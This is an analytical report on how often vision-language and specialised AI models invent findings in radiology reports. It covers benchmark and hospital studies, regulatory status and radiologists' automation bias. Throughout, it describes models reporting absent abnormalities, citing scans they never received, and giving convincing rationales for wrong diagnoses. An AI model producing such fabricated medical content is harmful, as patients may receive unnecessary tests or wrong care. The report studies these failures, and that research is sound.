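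The models failed on partly different questions. On a scale where 0 means two models' errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide, the average was 0.46. Gemini and LLaVA-NeXT, which both tended to say "yes", reached 0.82, while Gemini and Qwen2-VL reached 0.11. A vote among models can remove some of the errors they don't share. Wang and Li accepted a finding only if enough of the six models had named it.

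| Rule for accepting a finding | Absent findings wrongly reported | Real findings missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 models | 32.9% | 12.4% |
| At least 2 | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| At least 3 | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| At least 4 | 0.8% | 72.7% |
| Votes weighted by how well each model's confidence matches its accuracy | 9.9% | 35.8% |
| Votes weighted by each model's record on that finding | 5.0% | 51.9% |

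The paper's abstract reports a cut in fabrications of up to 84.8%, from 32.9% to 5.0%. The 32.9% comes from accepting every finding that any of the six models reports, which no hospital would do. The paper gives no matching figure for a single model, so the benefit over using just one is unknown. The rule that achieves the 84.8% cut also misses about half of all real findings, and 40% of the findings it reports are still false. A hospital might accept that trade-off for a second opinion, but not for a first draft that a busy radiologist may rely on.

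### Seven models in Aachen

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at RWTH Aachen University's hospital that used 180 cases, split equally between X-rays, CT and MRI. The researchers chose one image from each case that clearly showed the problem. Seven models, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0, read every image twice, once on its own and once with the patient's age, sex and complaint. Radiologists judged the readings.

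Of the 2,520 readings, 74.4% contained a fabricated finding. The rate ranged from 51.7% for Gemini 2.0 to 82.8% for Perplexity AI, and for X-rays alone it was 73.9%. ChatGPT-4o once reported a compression fracture on a normal scan of the spine. Cruder errors, such as mistaking a knee for an elbow, appeared in only 4.6% of readings.

Adding the patient's details lowered the fabrication rate from 81.4% to 67.4% and raised the share of correct diagnoses from 10.6% to 24.0%. The models often justified their answers with the symptoms, so they may not have read the images any better. Their descriptions were convincing. With the patient's details, ChatGPT-4o fabricated findings in 61.1% of readings, yet the radiologists judged that 93.9% of its descriptions fitted the diagnosis it gave.

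This study supports HalluCXR's main result with a better judging method, but its rates don't apply to routine work. The prompt asked for "the most likely diagnosis", which implies there is one, and a single slice is a poor substitute for a whole CT or MRI scan. The team ran the models between December 2024 and March 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them.

### Models built for radiology

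In Seoul, Lim and colleagues compared five specialised medical models. Three chest radiologists rated the models' reports alongside those originally written by radiologists, without knowing which were which. They judged 84.5% of the reports from AIRead, one of the five models, acceptable as written or with minor changes, compared with 74.3% of the radiologist-written reports. They found a serious and inexcusable miss in 5.3% of AIRead's reports and 13.9% of the radiologist-written ones.

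Those ratings are for whole reports, but the CT scans make it possible to count false findings separately. The table totals the results for all 15 findings the study checked in 478 patients.

| Author of report | Median length in words | Real findings named | False findings named | Reports rated acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 | 307 | 73 | 74.3% |
| AIRead | 10 | 494 | 265 | 84.5% |
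| MedGemma | 275 | 448 | 422 | 71.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 297 | 159 | 65.6% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 286 | 148 | 63.7% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 157 | 319 | 41.1% |

AIRead reported about 60% more real findings than the radiologists did, and more than three and a half times as many false ones. The raters still preferred its reports. They seem to have cared more about missed findings than added ones, since even MedGemma, which reported almost as many false findings as real ones, came close to the radiologists' acceptance rate. AIRead's hallucination rate of 0.3% excludes these false findings because the study defines hallucination narrowly.

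The raters saw the X-rays but not the CT scans, which probably explains part of their tolerance. A shadow that CT later rules out can look real on an X-ray, so some of the 265 are reasonable readings of an ambiguous image, not ungrounded claims. Heart size is the clearest example. About half of the X-rays were taken from the front, which makes the heart look larger than it is, and enlarged hearts account for 89 of AIRead's false findings. Ambiguity does not explain other errors, such as Lingshu's report of a breathing tube in a 66-year-old woman with a fever who had no tube.

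AIRead's design may explain why it rarely invents a patient history or an earlier scan. According to Lim and colleagues' supplement, its image encoder locates possible abnormalities and sorts them into 61 categories before the language model writes the report. This should keep the text close to what the encoder found, but it can't correct the encoder's mistakes.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the radiologists. Residents wrote most of the earlier reports, and the later ones date from a national strike, when senior radiologists had to cover the emergency department on top of their usual work. Two of the paper's senior authors hold shares in AIRead's maker, where one is chief technical officer and the other is medical director. A colleague with no ties to the company handled the data.

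#### The acceptance study

Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, trained a model on 8.8 million X-rays and reports from 42 hospitals and tested it on 2,145 other X-rays. Four radiologists decided whether they would sign each report as their own without changes. They accepted 70.5% of the model's reports, 73.3% of radiologists' reports and 29.6% of reports by GPT-4Vision, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2023.

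Experts would have declined to sign more than a quarter of other radiologists' reports without changes, which puts the model's score in context. Acceptance is not the same as accuracy, however. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* reprints an example in which the model correctly spotted a broken collarbone that was missing from the radiologist's report. The same AI report suggested a pneumothorax that none of the three reference radiologists saw, and mentioned a CT scan that the model had never received.

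*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review by Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), gives the study's false-positive figures. The readers found a false finding in 11.3% of their assessments of AI reports (971 of 8,580) and 9.7% of their assessments of radiologists' reports (831). They found missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. Each X-ray counts four times in these totals, once per reader. (The review's running text gives 1,527 as the AI's false-positive count, but that does not match 11.3% and is the number of misses by radiologists.)

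A second study reached a similar result with other readers. They found 88.4% of AI reports and 89.2% of radiologists' reports acceptable by the ordinary standard, though the AI did worse by a stricter one, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. The Seoul study, by contrast, may not provide independent support. Lim and colleagues cite Hong and colleagues' paper as their reference for AIRead, so both favourable results probably concern versions of one product.

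#### Does specialised training help?

The gap between 70.5% and 29.6% is good evidence that it does, because both models reported on the same X-rays and the same radiologists judged them. But the comparison covers only one specialised model and one early general-purpose model. The Seoul results show that medical training alone does not ensure accuracy, since two thirds of the findings Lingshu named were false.

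Alshahrani and Behzad (2026) come to the opposite conclusion in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, reporting that general-purpose models gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time and medical models 51.3%. Those figures come from Med-HALT, which Wang and Li describe as a test of text-only questions. The gap may show that medical training damages a model's general knowledge, but it is not evidence about reading images.

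### What the rates would mean for 1,000 X-rays

If a clinic takes 1,000 chest X-rays and 800 are normal, multiplying each published rate by 800 gives a rough estimate of how many healthy patients would get a report with at least one false finding.

| Author of report | Rate applied | Reports with a false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 713 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 432 |
| GPT-5.1, lowest rate consistent with its other two prompts | 31% | 248 |
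| Hong and colleagues' specialised model | 11.3% | 90 |
| Radiologists in the same study | 9.7% | 78 |

The specialised model does much better than GPT-5.1 even under the assumption most favourable to GPT-5.1. The exact ratio is not very reliable, because software counted the errors in one study and radiologists counted them in the other. The 11.3% also comes from a mix of normal and abnormal X-rays, so the rate on normal ones alone could be higher or lower.

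As with MedGemma's pneumothorax reports, positive findings are less likely to be right when a disease is rare. In Seoul, where 42% of the patients had an effusion, 138 of the 160 effusions AIRead reported were real, or 86%. If only 50 of the clinic's 1,000 patients had one and AIRead kept the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, it would report 34 real effusions and 76 false ones, so only 31% of its effusion reports would be right. At their Seoul rates, the radiologists would report 22 real effusions and 24 false ones. The false-positive rate would probably be lower among healthier patients, whose X-rays are easier to read, but it would have to be much lower for 86% of AIRead's effusion reports to be right.

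### The wider evidence

Huang and colleagues systematically reviewed 101 studies of AI report writing published up to May 2026. They judged 15 to be at moderate risk of bias, 72 at high risk, 14 at serious risk and none at low risk. Only five were prospective studies or tests in real use, and only 36 reported any clinically relevant result, such as experts' ratings, errors or time taken. Many relied on text-similarity scores.

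All 68 technical studies had high or serious problems in how they handled failed or unusable reports. If researchers drop those reports without saying so, their error rates, including rates of fabricated findings, look lower than they should. The reviewers could not combine the results on false findings because each study defined and counted them differently, and they rated the certainty of the safety evidence as very low. They support using such systems only after local testing and with a clinician in charge.

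The newest general-purpose models in these counts are GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, so none of the counts covers the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The MC-CXR experiment included some newer models, but they only chose labels from a list, so its results are weak evidence of how they would report findings that are not there in a full report. AIRead was the only specialised commercial model in the Seoul comparison, because the team could find no other on the market at the time.

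## What is known from hospitals that use AI draft reports?

A false finding in an AI draft enters a patient's record only if a radiologist signs the report with the finding still in it. Error rates from test sets don't measure how often that happens. The most detailed evidence from routine care comes from Northwestern University's hospitals, where Huang and colleagues studied the in-house drafting system from November 2023 to April 2024.

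### The Northwestern system in use

The team trained the model on about 4.2 million of the health system's own X-ray studies, covering every part of the body. It is very small by current standards, with 125 million parameters in the language model and 86 million in the image encoder. It drafts reports for all 12 hospitals on a single graphics processor that costs about $4 an hour.

When an X-ray is complete, a server finds the patient's most recent previous X-ray of the same body part and passes both to the model with the accompanying text. The model typically writes a draft in three seconds. Radiologists can then select the draft by hand or by voice in their reporting software, edit it and sign the report. Only fully qualified radiologists may use the drafts, and they must attest that they interpreted the images independently. Other clinicians see only the signed report, but a database stores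 the draft, the final text and the time taken.

Twenty-two radiologists used drafts for 11,980 readings, about four fifths of them chest X-rays. For comparison, the same radiologists had read another 11,980 X-rays without drafts. The average time per study, counted from when the radiologist opened it, was 15.5% shorter with a draft (159.8 seconds, compared with 189.2 without). Times did not change significantly among colleagues who never used the drafts.

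The time saved varied widely between radiologists. According to the individual times in Huang and colleagues' supplement, seven of the 22 radiologists were slower with drafts, and the busiest one saved less than three seconds per reading. Another went from 143.5 to 84.8 seconds per reading over 2,993 readings, which accounts for about 49 of the 63 hours that the whole group saved. The statistical result still held when the team left out each radiologist in turn. A radiologist whose reading time falls by 41% may be dictating less or checking less, and the two can't be distinguished from the times alone.

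### Why the figures do not count fabrications

To check quality, other radiologists reviewed 800 of the signed reports, half of them written with AI drafts. They interpreted each X-ray themselves, then graded the report without knowing whether AI had helped. They detected no difference in accuracy or in the types of error they recorded, which included omissions and "extraneous content".

This result is evidence against a large effect, but 400 assisted reports are too few to rule out a small one. The number of fabrications in signed reports depends on how many the model drafts and what share radiologists catch, and the study measured neither. The table shows three possibilities, using invented rates.

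| Drafts with a fabrication | Share caught | Drafted in 11,980 readings | Signed | Expected among the 400 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 599 | 30 | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 1,198 | 120 | 4 |
| 20% | 80% | 2,396 | 479 | 16 |

The reviewers would probably have missed the effect in the first two cases because they often disagreed, giving unanimous accuracy grades to only 61.4% of the studies.

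Later corrections are an even weaker check, because someone must first notice the error. Radiologists corrected 17 of the assisted reports and 16 of the others, about 0.14% in each group. In the acceptance study by Hong and colleagues, readers found a false finding in 9.7% of their assessments of radiologists' reports, so corrections probably capture only a small share of errors.

The study also measured how much the radiologists rewrote the drafts. The *word error rate* is the number of words they substituted, added or deleted, divided by the number of words in the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays, or about 31 changes per 100 words, and 0.63 for other X-rays. But like the word-overlap scores used on test sets, the measure doesn't account for meaning. Rewording "The heart is normal in size" as "Heart size is normal" gives a rate of 0.67, twice the 0.33 for changing "There is a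 small left pneumothorax" to "There is no left pneumothorax", which reverses the finding.

Some of the rewriting was probably stylistic. The model was trained to write in the style of the radiologist named in its prompt, but in clinical use the prompt contains one fixed name for all chest X-rays and one for all other X-rays, whoever is reading them. A low word error rate is equally hard to interpret, since a radiologist who signs a false draft unchanged produces a rate of zero.

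#### Agreement between drafts and radiologists

The supplement does contain some evidence about the drafts themselves. The team ran a labeller on the drafts for 5,000 chest X-rays and on the reports that radiologists had written without using them. For each finding it calculated an F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2B}{2B+D+R},$$

where $B$ is the number of X-rays on which both reports named the finding, $D$ the number on which only the draft did, and $R$ the number on which only the radiologist did. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The average over 14 categories was 0.426. For a finding with exactly that score, there would be about 27 disagreements for every 10 X-rays on which both reports named it.

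The drafts therefore needed real checking, at least for some findings. But the score doesn't separate fabrications ($D$) from omissions ($R$), and the average gives rare findings as much weight as common ones.

A test of pneumothorax alerts came closer to counting fabrications. For 11 weeks in early 2024, a program searched the drafts for any that described a new and serious pneumothorax. It excluded patients who had recently had chest surgery and drafts that called the pneumothorax tiny or stable. The program flagged 78 of 97,651 drafts, and the radiologists' signed reports confirmed a pneumothorax in 56. The other 22 look like fabrications, though the radiologists may have missed a few real cases. Some radiologists may also have seen the drafts while writing their reports, so the signed reports are not a fully independent check.

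Twenty-two is a small number for so many X-rays, but it counts only one finding, and only after strict filtering. The program also missed 9 of the 33 cases that met its criteria and that led a radiologist to alert the patient's doctors. In eight of the nine, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft said there was no significant pneumothorax.

The alerts went only to a database during the test, but some could have helped patients. One emergency patient went home after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later.

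### What radiologists changed

The supplement prints ten drafts with the radiologists' edits. They show why a count of changed words says so little about errors:

- **Lung transplant candidate.** The draft described markings at the base of the lungs "suggestive of fibrosis" (scarring). The radiologist replaced this with subtle markings at the edges of the lungs and added a new, poorly defined spot in the right lung. The edit toned down one claim and repaired an omission that could have mattered more.
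- **Patient whose chest drain had just come out.** The draft said that fluid in the lungs "has improved", and the radiologist changed this to "is unchanged". The model had received an earlier X-ray in this case, so it was not inventing a comparison from nothing, but it got the comparison wrong.
- **Painful knee.** The draft said that the spaces in the joint were preserved. The radiologist reported mild narrowing and changed arthritis behind the kneecap to arthritis in all three parts of the knee.
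- **Suspected pneumonia.** The radiologist added that the aorta looked enlarged, as it had on an earlier CT scan. The model receives only X-rays, so it could not have made that comparison.

The radiologists changed the content of the draft in all four cases, and in the first three, a reader who trusted the draft could have signed a report containing an error. The team chose the examples as representative edits, not as a random sample of errors, so they can't be used to estimate how often errors occur.

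Northwestern's database holds every draft alongside the signed report, so researchers could calculate a rate of unsupported statements. Independent radiologists could check a random sample of drafts against the images, mark each unsupported statement, and see which ones remain in the signed reports. They would have to examine the images again, because the first radiologist may have left a sentence unchanged without checking it.

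### From X-rays to CT

Northwestern has since extended drafting to CT. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) previews a conference talk on 52,230 scans, mostly of the brain, abdomen and chest. Radiologists used drafts between January and April 2025, and the team compared their reading times with those for earlier scans read without drafts. The drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, or nearly a quarter of the time. The rate of later corrections did not differ.

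Saving minutes matters much more to a busy department than saving half a minute per X-ray, and it leaves more room for a change in how carefully people read. A CT scan contains many images, so a radiologist may have to search several to rule out a finding that the draft names. The preview mentions no blinded review of accuracy like the one for X-rays, so the correction rate is the only sign of quality, and it has the same weakness as before.

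Neither study assigned drafts at random. Radiologists chose when to use the template, so they may have skipped it for difficult cases or when they saw that a draft was poor.

### How far draft reporting has spread

The largest reported use is at Radiology Partners, a US company. Its technology division, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, sells radiology software and in November 2025 bought Cognita, which develops vision-language models. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners, Mosaic acquire Cognita Imaging*, those models are part of Mosaic Drafting, which drafts preliminary results from X-rays and head CT scans for physicians to confirm.

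Nina Kottler, Mosaic's chief medical AI officer, said in an interview with Hall (2026, *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*) that drafts improved efficiency by 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays, based on eight million reports. If efficiency is measured in reports per hour, a 31% gain means 24% less time per report. Kottler also cited an average 40% improvement in detection when radiologists use AI.

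These figures come from the company and cover more than 600 times as many reports as the Northwestern X-ray study. Mosaic compares AI output with signed reports, but the interview gives no rate of false findings in either drafts or signed reports. Earlier company figures for Cognita's chest X-ray model, reported in AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*, were an 18% gain in efficiency and a 16% to 65% improvement in detecting certain findings. Better detection means fewer omissions, but a model that omits less can also fabricate more, as AIRead's results in Seoul showed.

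Other companies sell drafting software that isn't tied to one AI model. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes Presto, on sale since June 2026, which puts findings from AI models into each radiologist's own template. The practice chooses the models, which can be commercial, open-source or built in-house. Two hospitals with the same drafting product may therefore see very different rates of fabrication. Using the radiologist's own template may also make it harder to tell which sentences the AI wrote.

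### Designation and clearance

In the United States, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that interprets medical images. Three makers of drafting software announced in 2026 that the FDA had given their products a *Breakthrough Device Designation*. The designation gives a company priority with the agency while it seeks permission to sell a product, but it does not mean the FDA has found the product safe and effective.

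In March, Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced that Cognita's chest X-ray model had received the FDA's breakthrough device designation. Aidoc's First Read received the next one in June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). First Read drafts chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026).

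The third, for Harrison.ai, came in late November. The company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), states that its drafting software is for investigational use only, that the FDA has not cleared it, and that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have ever received permission for sale. The company reports that drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In its internal tests on 14 important types of finding, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that radiologists had missed when working alone. The company gives no matching figure for invented findings in the drafts.

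The FDA does not appear to have cleared any product that drafts a full report from an image. A June 2026 news article reposted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026) said that none of the drafting tools from Cognita, Aidoc, Harrison.ai and Voio had authorization. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the agency cleared a related product in September. That product is built on a foundation model (a large model trained for many uses) and marks suspected abnormalities on the image, but the radiologist still writes the report.

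| Product | What it produces | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern's model | Draft reports on X-rays and CT scans | In use within its own health system |
| Cognita CXR (Mosaic) | Draft findings on chest X-rays | US Breakthrough designation, March 2026 |
| First Read (Aidoc) | Draft reports on chest X-rays | US Breakthrough designation, June 2026 |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | Draft radiology reports | US Breakthrough designation, November 2026 |
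| DeepHealth's chest X-ray software | Marks on the image | Cleared in the US, September 2026 |
| M4CXR (Deepnoid) | Draft reports on chest X-rays | Approved in South Korea, 2026 |
| Vara's breast-screening software | Final reports on normal screens only | European certificate, September 2026 |

Hospitals can use drafts before the FDA clears a product partly because the rules are less clear for software that a health system builds for its own doctors. A related question is how the rules apply when a company sells a general model and the buyer adapts it. AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation* reports that Mosaic has asked the FDA to clarify when vision-language models count as medical devices. Mosaic argues that a model designed and marketed for diagnosis is a device even if the buyer trains it further. Mosaic has a commercial interest in the answer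 because such a rule would also bind its competitors.

Kim (2026), in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*, reports that South Korea's regulator approved M4CXR, which drafts chest X-ray reports covering 41 types of finding. Deepnoid's trial used past X-rays from several hospitals to compare the rate of incorrect diagnoses in the drafts with the rate in radiologists' reports. The company says the drafts were no worse by the trial's standard. That rate combines fabrications with other errors.

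BizHankook's *Beyond Interpretation to Judgment* reports that Pusan National University Hospital, which has more than 1,200 beds, was the first to sign a supply contract for M4CXR. The article gives the product's hallucination rate as below 0.2% but doesn't define hallucination. The figure is hard to interpret without a definition, because AIRead's 0.3% rate in Seoul was based on one that excluded 265 false findings.

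The position in Europe is less clear. Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that Vara's certificate lets its software issue reports on normal breast screens in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. The software has more autonomy than any of the drafting products, but its task is much narrower. Because it reports only screens it classifies as normal, the main danger is a missed cancer rather than an invented one. The certificate doesn't show that European regulators have approved software to draft reports on abnormal scans.

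### The "basilar ganglia"

The best-known individual error comes from Google's 2024 research demonstration of its Med-Gemini medical models. One example, an AI report on a head CT scan, mentioned an old stroke in the "left basilar ganglia", a structure that does not exist. The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain, while the basilar artery supplies the brainstem.

Hayden Field reported in The Verge in August 2025 that the neurologist Bryan Moore had noticed the error and alerted Google. Google called it a misspelling and changed the term in its blog post, then restored the original wording. Google said in an added note that "basilar" was a common transcription error for "basal" that the model had learned from its training data, and that the meaning of the report was unchanged. The research paper still contained the error when Field's article appeared.

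Google's explanation is plausible, since a model trained on dictated reports will learn their mistakes along with their facts. If it is right, the model used the wrong name for a real part of the brain, which is a milder error than inventing a stroke. No patient was involved, but a doctor who read "basilar" as a reference to the artery could look for damage in the wrong place. The paper's many authors also missed the error, which suggests that mistakes that sound like ordinary medical language are easy to overlook.

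### General chatbots and patients' own scans

Patients can also bypass the hospital and give a scan to a general chatbot. In October 2024, Elon Musk invited users of X to submit X-rays and other medical images to Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Doctors who tried it posted examples of its mistakes, including a missed case of tuberculosis and a breast image that Grok mistook for testicles. These doctors already knew the right answers, so their posts are evidence that Grok made errors, but not that it misled anyone.

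There is no comparably documented case of a patient or clinician acting on a chatbot's false description of a scan. Such cases would be hard to find because the conversation is private, the user may never show it to a doctor, and a patient who is falsely reassured may not seek the second opinion that would expose the mistake. Patients without medical training can see the scan but usually can't check what the chatbot says about it, which also puts them in much the same position as blind people using a description app.

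### Why harm could go unrecorded

Published accounts of AI draft reporting contain no confirmed case in which a fabricated finding harmed a patient. Harrison.ai says it has processed more than 16 million studies in over 20 countries with no serious incidents reported. This is weak evidence that drafting is safe, because the company's established products detect abnormalities and its drafting software is still investigational.

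The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. The main public record of medical device injuries in the United States is the FDA's MAUDE database, which relies on manufacturers, hospitals and others to report them. Software a hospital built for itself has no outside manufacturer to file a report, and a general chatbot is not sold as a medical device. Even with a commercial drafting product, someone would first have to recognise that a false sentence came from the AI. The signed report does not have to show which words the AI wrote, and Northwestern's clinicians never see the draft.

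Legal responsibility may also lead investigators to record the error under the radiologist's name. Kwon Min-ji, a lawyer quoted by BizHankook, says that current Korean law holds the doctor who gave final approval responsible for a misdiagnosis, even if AI generated the findings. A hospital reviewing the case might then classify it as an ordinary misreading and never retrieve the AI draft.

Some fabrications would not look like errors. If a radiologist signs an AI draft that describes a small pneumothorax that isn't there, the patient's doctor may order another X-ray the next day. When that X-ray shows normal lungs, the doctor would naturally conclude that the pneumothorax has healed, as small ones often do. The patient has had an unnecessary X-ray and perhaps a night in hospital, and the medical record wrongly shows a recovery.

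## How often do radiologists catch a false statement from AI?

No published experiment appears to have counted how many false sentences radiologists delete from a real model's draft reports. In the closest studies, readers saw AI advice that the researchers knew was wrong. Radiologists in one study followed the wrong advice about a third of the time. In another, the least experienced readers correctly rated fewer than one in five of the cases with misleading advice. Most of the studies had ten readers or fewer, and most used marks on an image or categories on a scale rather than prose.

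### Two kinds of mistake

Automation bias, or undue trust in an automated suggestion, can cause two kinds of mistake. A radiologist may accept a false finding, for example by signing a draft that reports a pneumothorax when the X-ray shows a fully expanded lung. A radiologist may also miss a real finding because the AI did not mention it. If a draft omits a small lung nodule, a radiologist who would have spotted it without the AI may search less carefully or dismiss a faint shadow.

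Researchers first described the bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026). Part of the bias also applies to advice from people. In one experiment in the review, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Radiologists may sometimes be warier of software than of colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* covers screening in which a second reader checks the first reader's opinion. When a wrong first opinion came from an AI, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high as when it came from a person.

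### Accepting a false finding

In the most cited experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from clearly normal to very suspicious and guides follow-up. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

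| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the 27 radiologists gave the correct rating only about 27% of the time on average. Even the very experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, got more than half of these cases wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

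The drop between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong advice, because the left-hand column includes the benefit of correct advice. The team did not test the radiologists without a suggestion, as Diagnostic Imaging noted. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, correct advice raised their accuracy by about 15 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 45.

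Only a wrong category that is too high resembles a fabricated finding, and inexperienced readers were especially prone to follow such suggestions. They averaged 4.0 on the team's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested false findings more directly. Nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial AI product and once without. On half of the scans, the software had marked at least one spot that was not an aneurysm, usually a harmless loop or branch of a blood vessel. Each radiologist therefore judged these spots both with and without the false mark.

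Each group of three readers made 30 judgements of falsely marked spots. The table shows how many times a reader rated the spot "certainly not present", the lowest of four ratings, and how many times a reader recommended a follow-up MRI scan.

| Radiologists | "Certainly not present" without AI | With AI | MRI recommended without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
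| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

False marks more than doubled the number of MRI scans that the inexperienced readers recommended, but had no measurable effect on the very experienced readers. With only three people in each group, some of that contrast could reflect differences between individuals. The spots were also hard to judge. Even without a mark, the nine readers did not rule out an aneurysm with certainty in 34 of 90 judgements, so a false mark often reinforced a doubt that a reader might have had anyway. An invented finding in a draft report may be easier to reject when that part of the image looks normal, because the image gives the reader no such reason for doubt.

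The inexperienced readers also gained from trusting the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with AI, while the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%. (The second change was not statistically significant.)

Radiologists may still have to deal with an AI finding after recognising it as false. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Another said referring doctors become uneasy when they learn of a positive AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. When AI drafts the report, other clinicians may never see a sentence the radiologist rejects, which should make it easier to delete.

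### Overlooking what the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first interpreted 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score. A camera tracked their eyes both times. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 normal cases that it marked.

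Of the 14 cancers that the software failed to mark, the median reader found 71% (10) when reading alone and 39% (between five and six) with AI. These experienced readers therefore lost nearly half of these detections when they used AI, although experience had protected Kim and colleagues' readers from false marks.

The false marks in the mammography study seemed to do no harm, and may have helped. Median specificity on the 14 normal cases rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of these cases, where the AI placed three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the 10 readers wrongly flagged the woman for recall when reading without AI, but only two did when they could see the marks. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance. If so, the result shows that radiologists can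 dismiss a weak warning, but it is little evidence of how they would treat a confident sentence in a draft.

Readers flagged both fewer normal cases and fewer missed cancers in the second round. Everyone read without AI first, so readers becoming generally more cautious about recalling women could explain some of both changes. That shift would have to be large to explain a fall from 71% to 39%.

In the eye-tracking data, the readers seem to have searched slightly less when the AI missed a cancer. They made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second, down from 0.47, a difference of less than one fixation over 25 seconds. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the search itself contracted, but the change seems too small to explain the lost cancers by itself. The readers may have looked at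 many of those cancers and decided that an unmarked shadow wasn't worth a recall. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that fixations were a little shorter on normal cases with false marks, which the researchers interpret as a quicker and more superficial review.

Other studies support the general pattern. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a Dutch eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists with AI support looked longer at the marked areas and less at the rest of the breast. This helps when the marks are right, but leaves less attention for a cancer elsewhere. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research on computer-aided detection, predating current AI, which found that incorrect prompts led readers to miss cancers they had identified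 without the computer.

### Do heatmaps help?

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. In principle, it lets a radiologist notice when the model relied on the wrong area.

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026), six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read first alone, then with an AI's suggested category, and finally with the category and a heatmap. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step, making them wrong but still plausible. The radiologists saw the AI's advice before deciding in half of the altered readings, and in the other half they decided first and could then revise.

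| When the radiologist saw the wrong advice | Followed it, category only | Followed it, category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| After a first decision | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Each percentage comes from 180 readings. When readers saw only the AI's category before making their own decision, the least experienced followed wrong advice 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%. Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own reading before opening the AI's, but these results only weakly support that, since deciding first made little difference.

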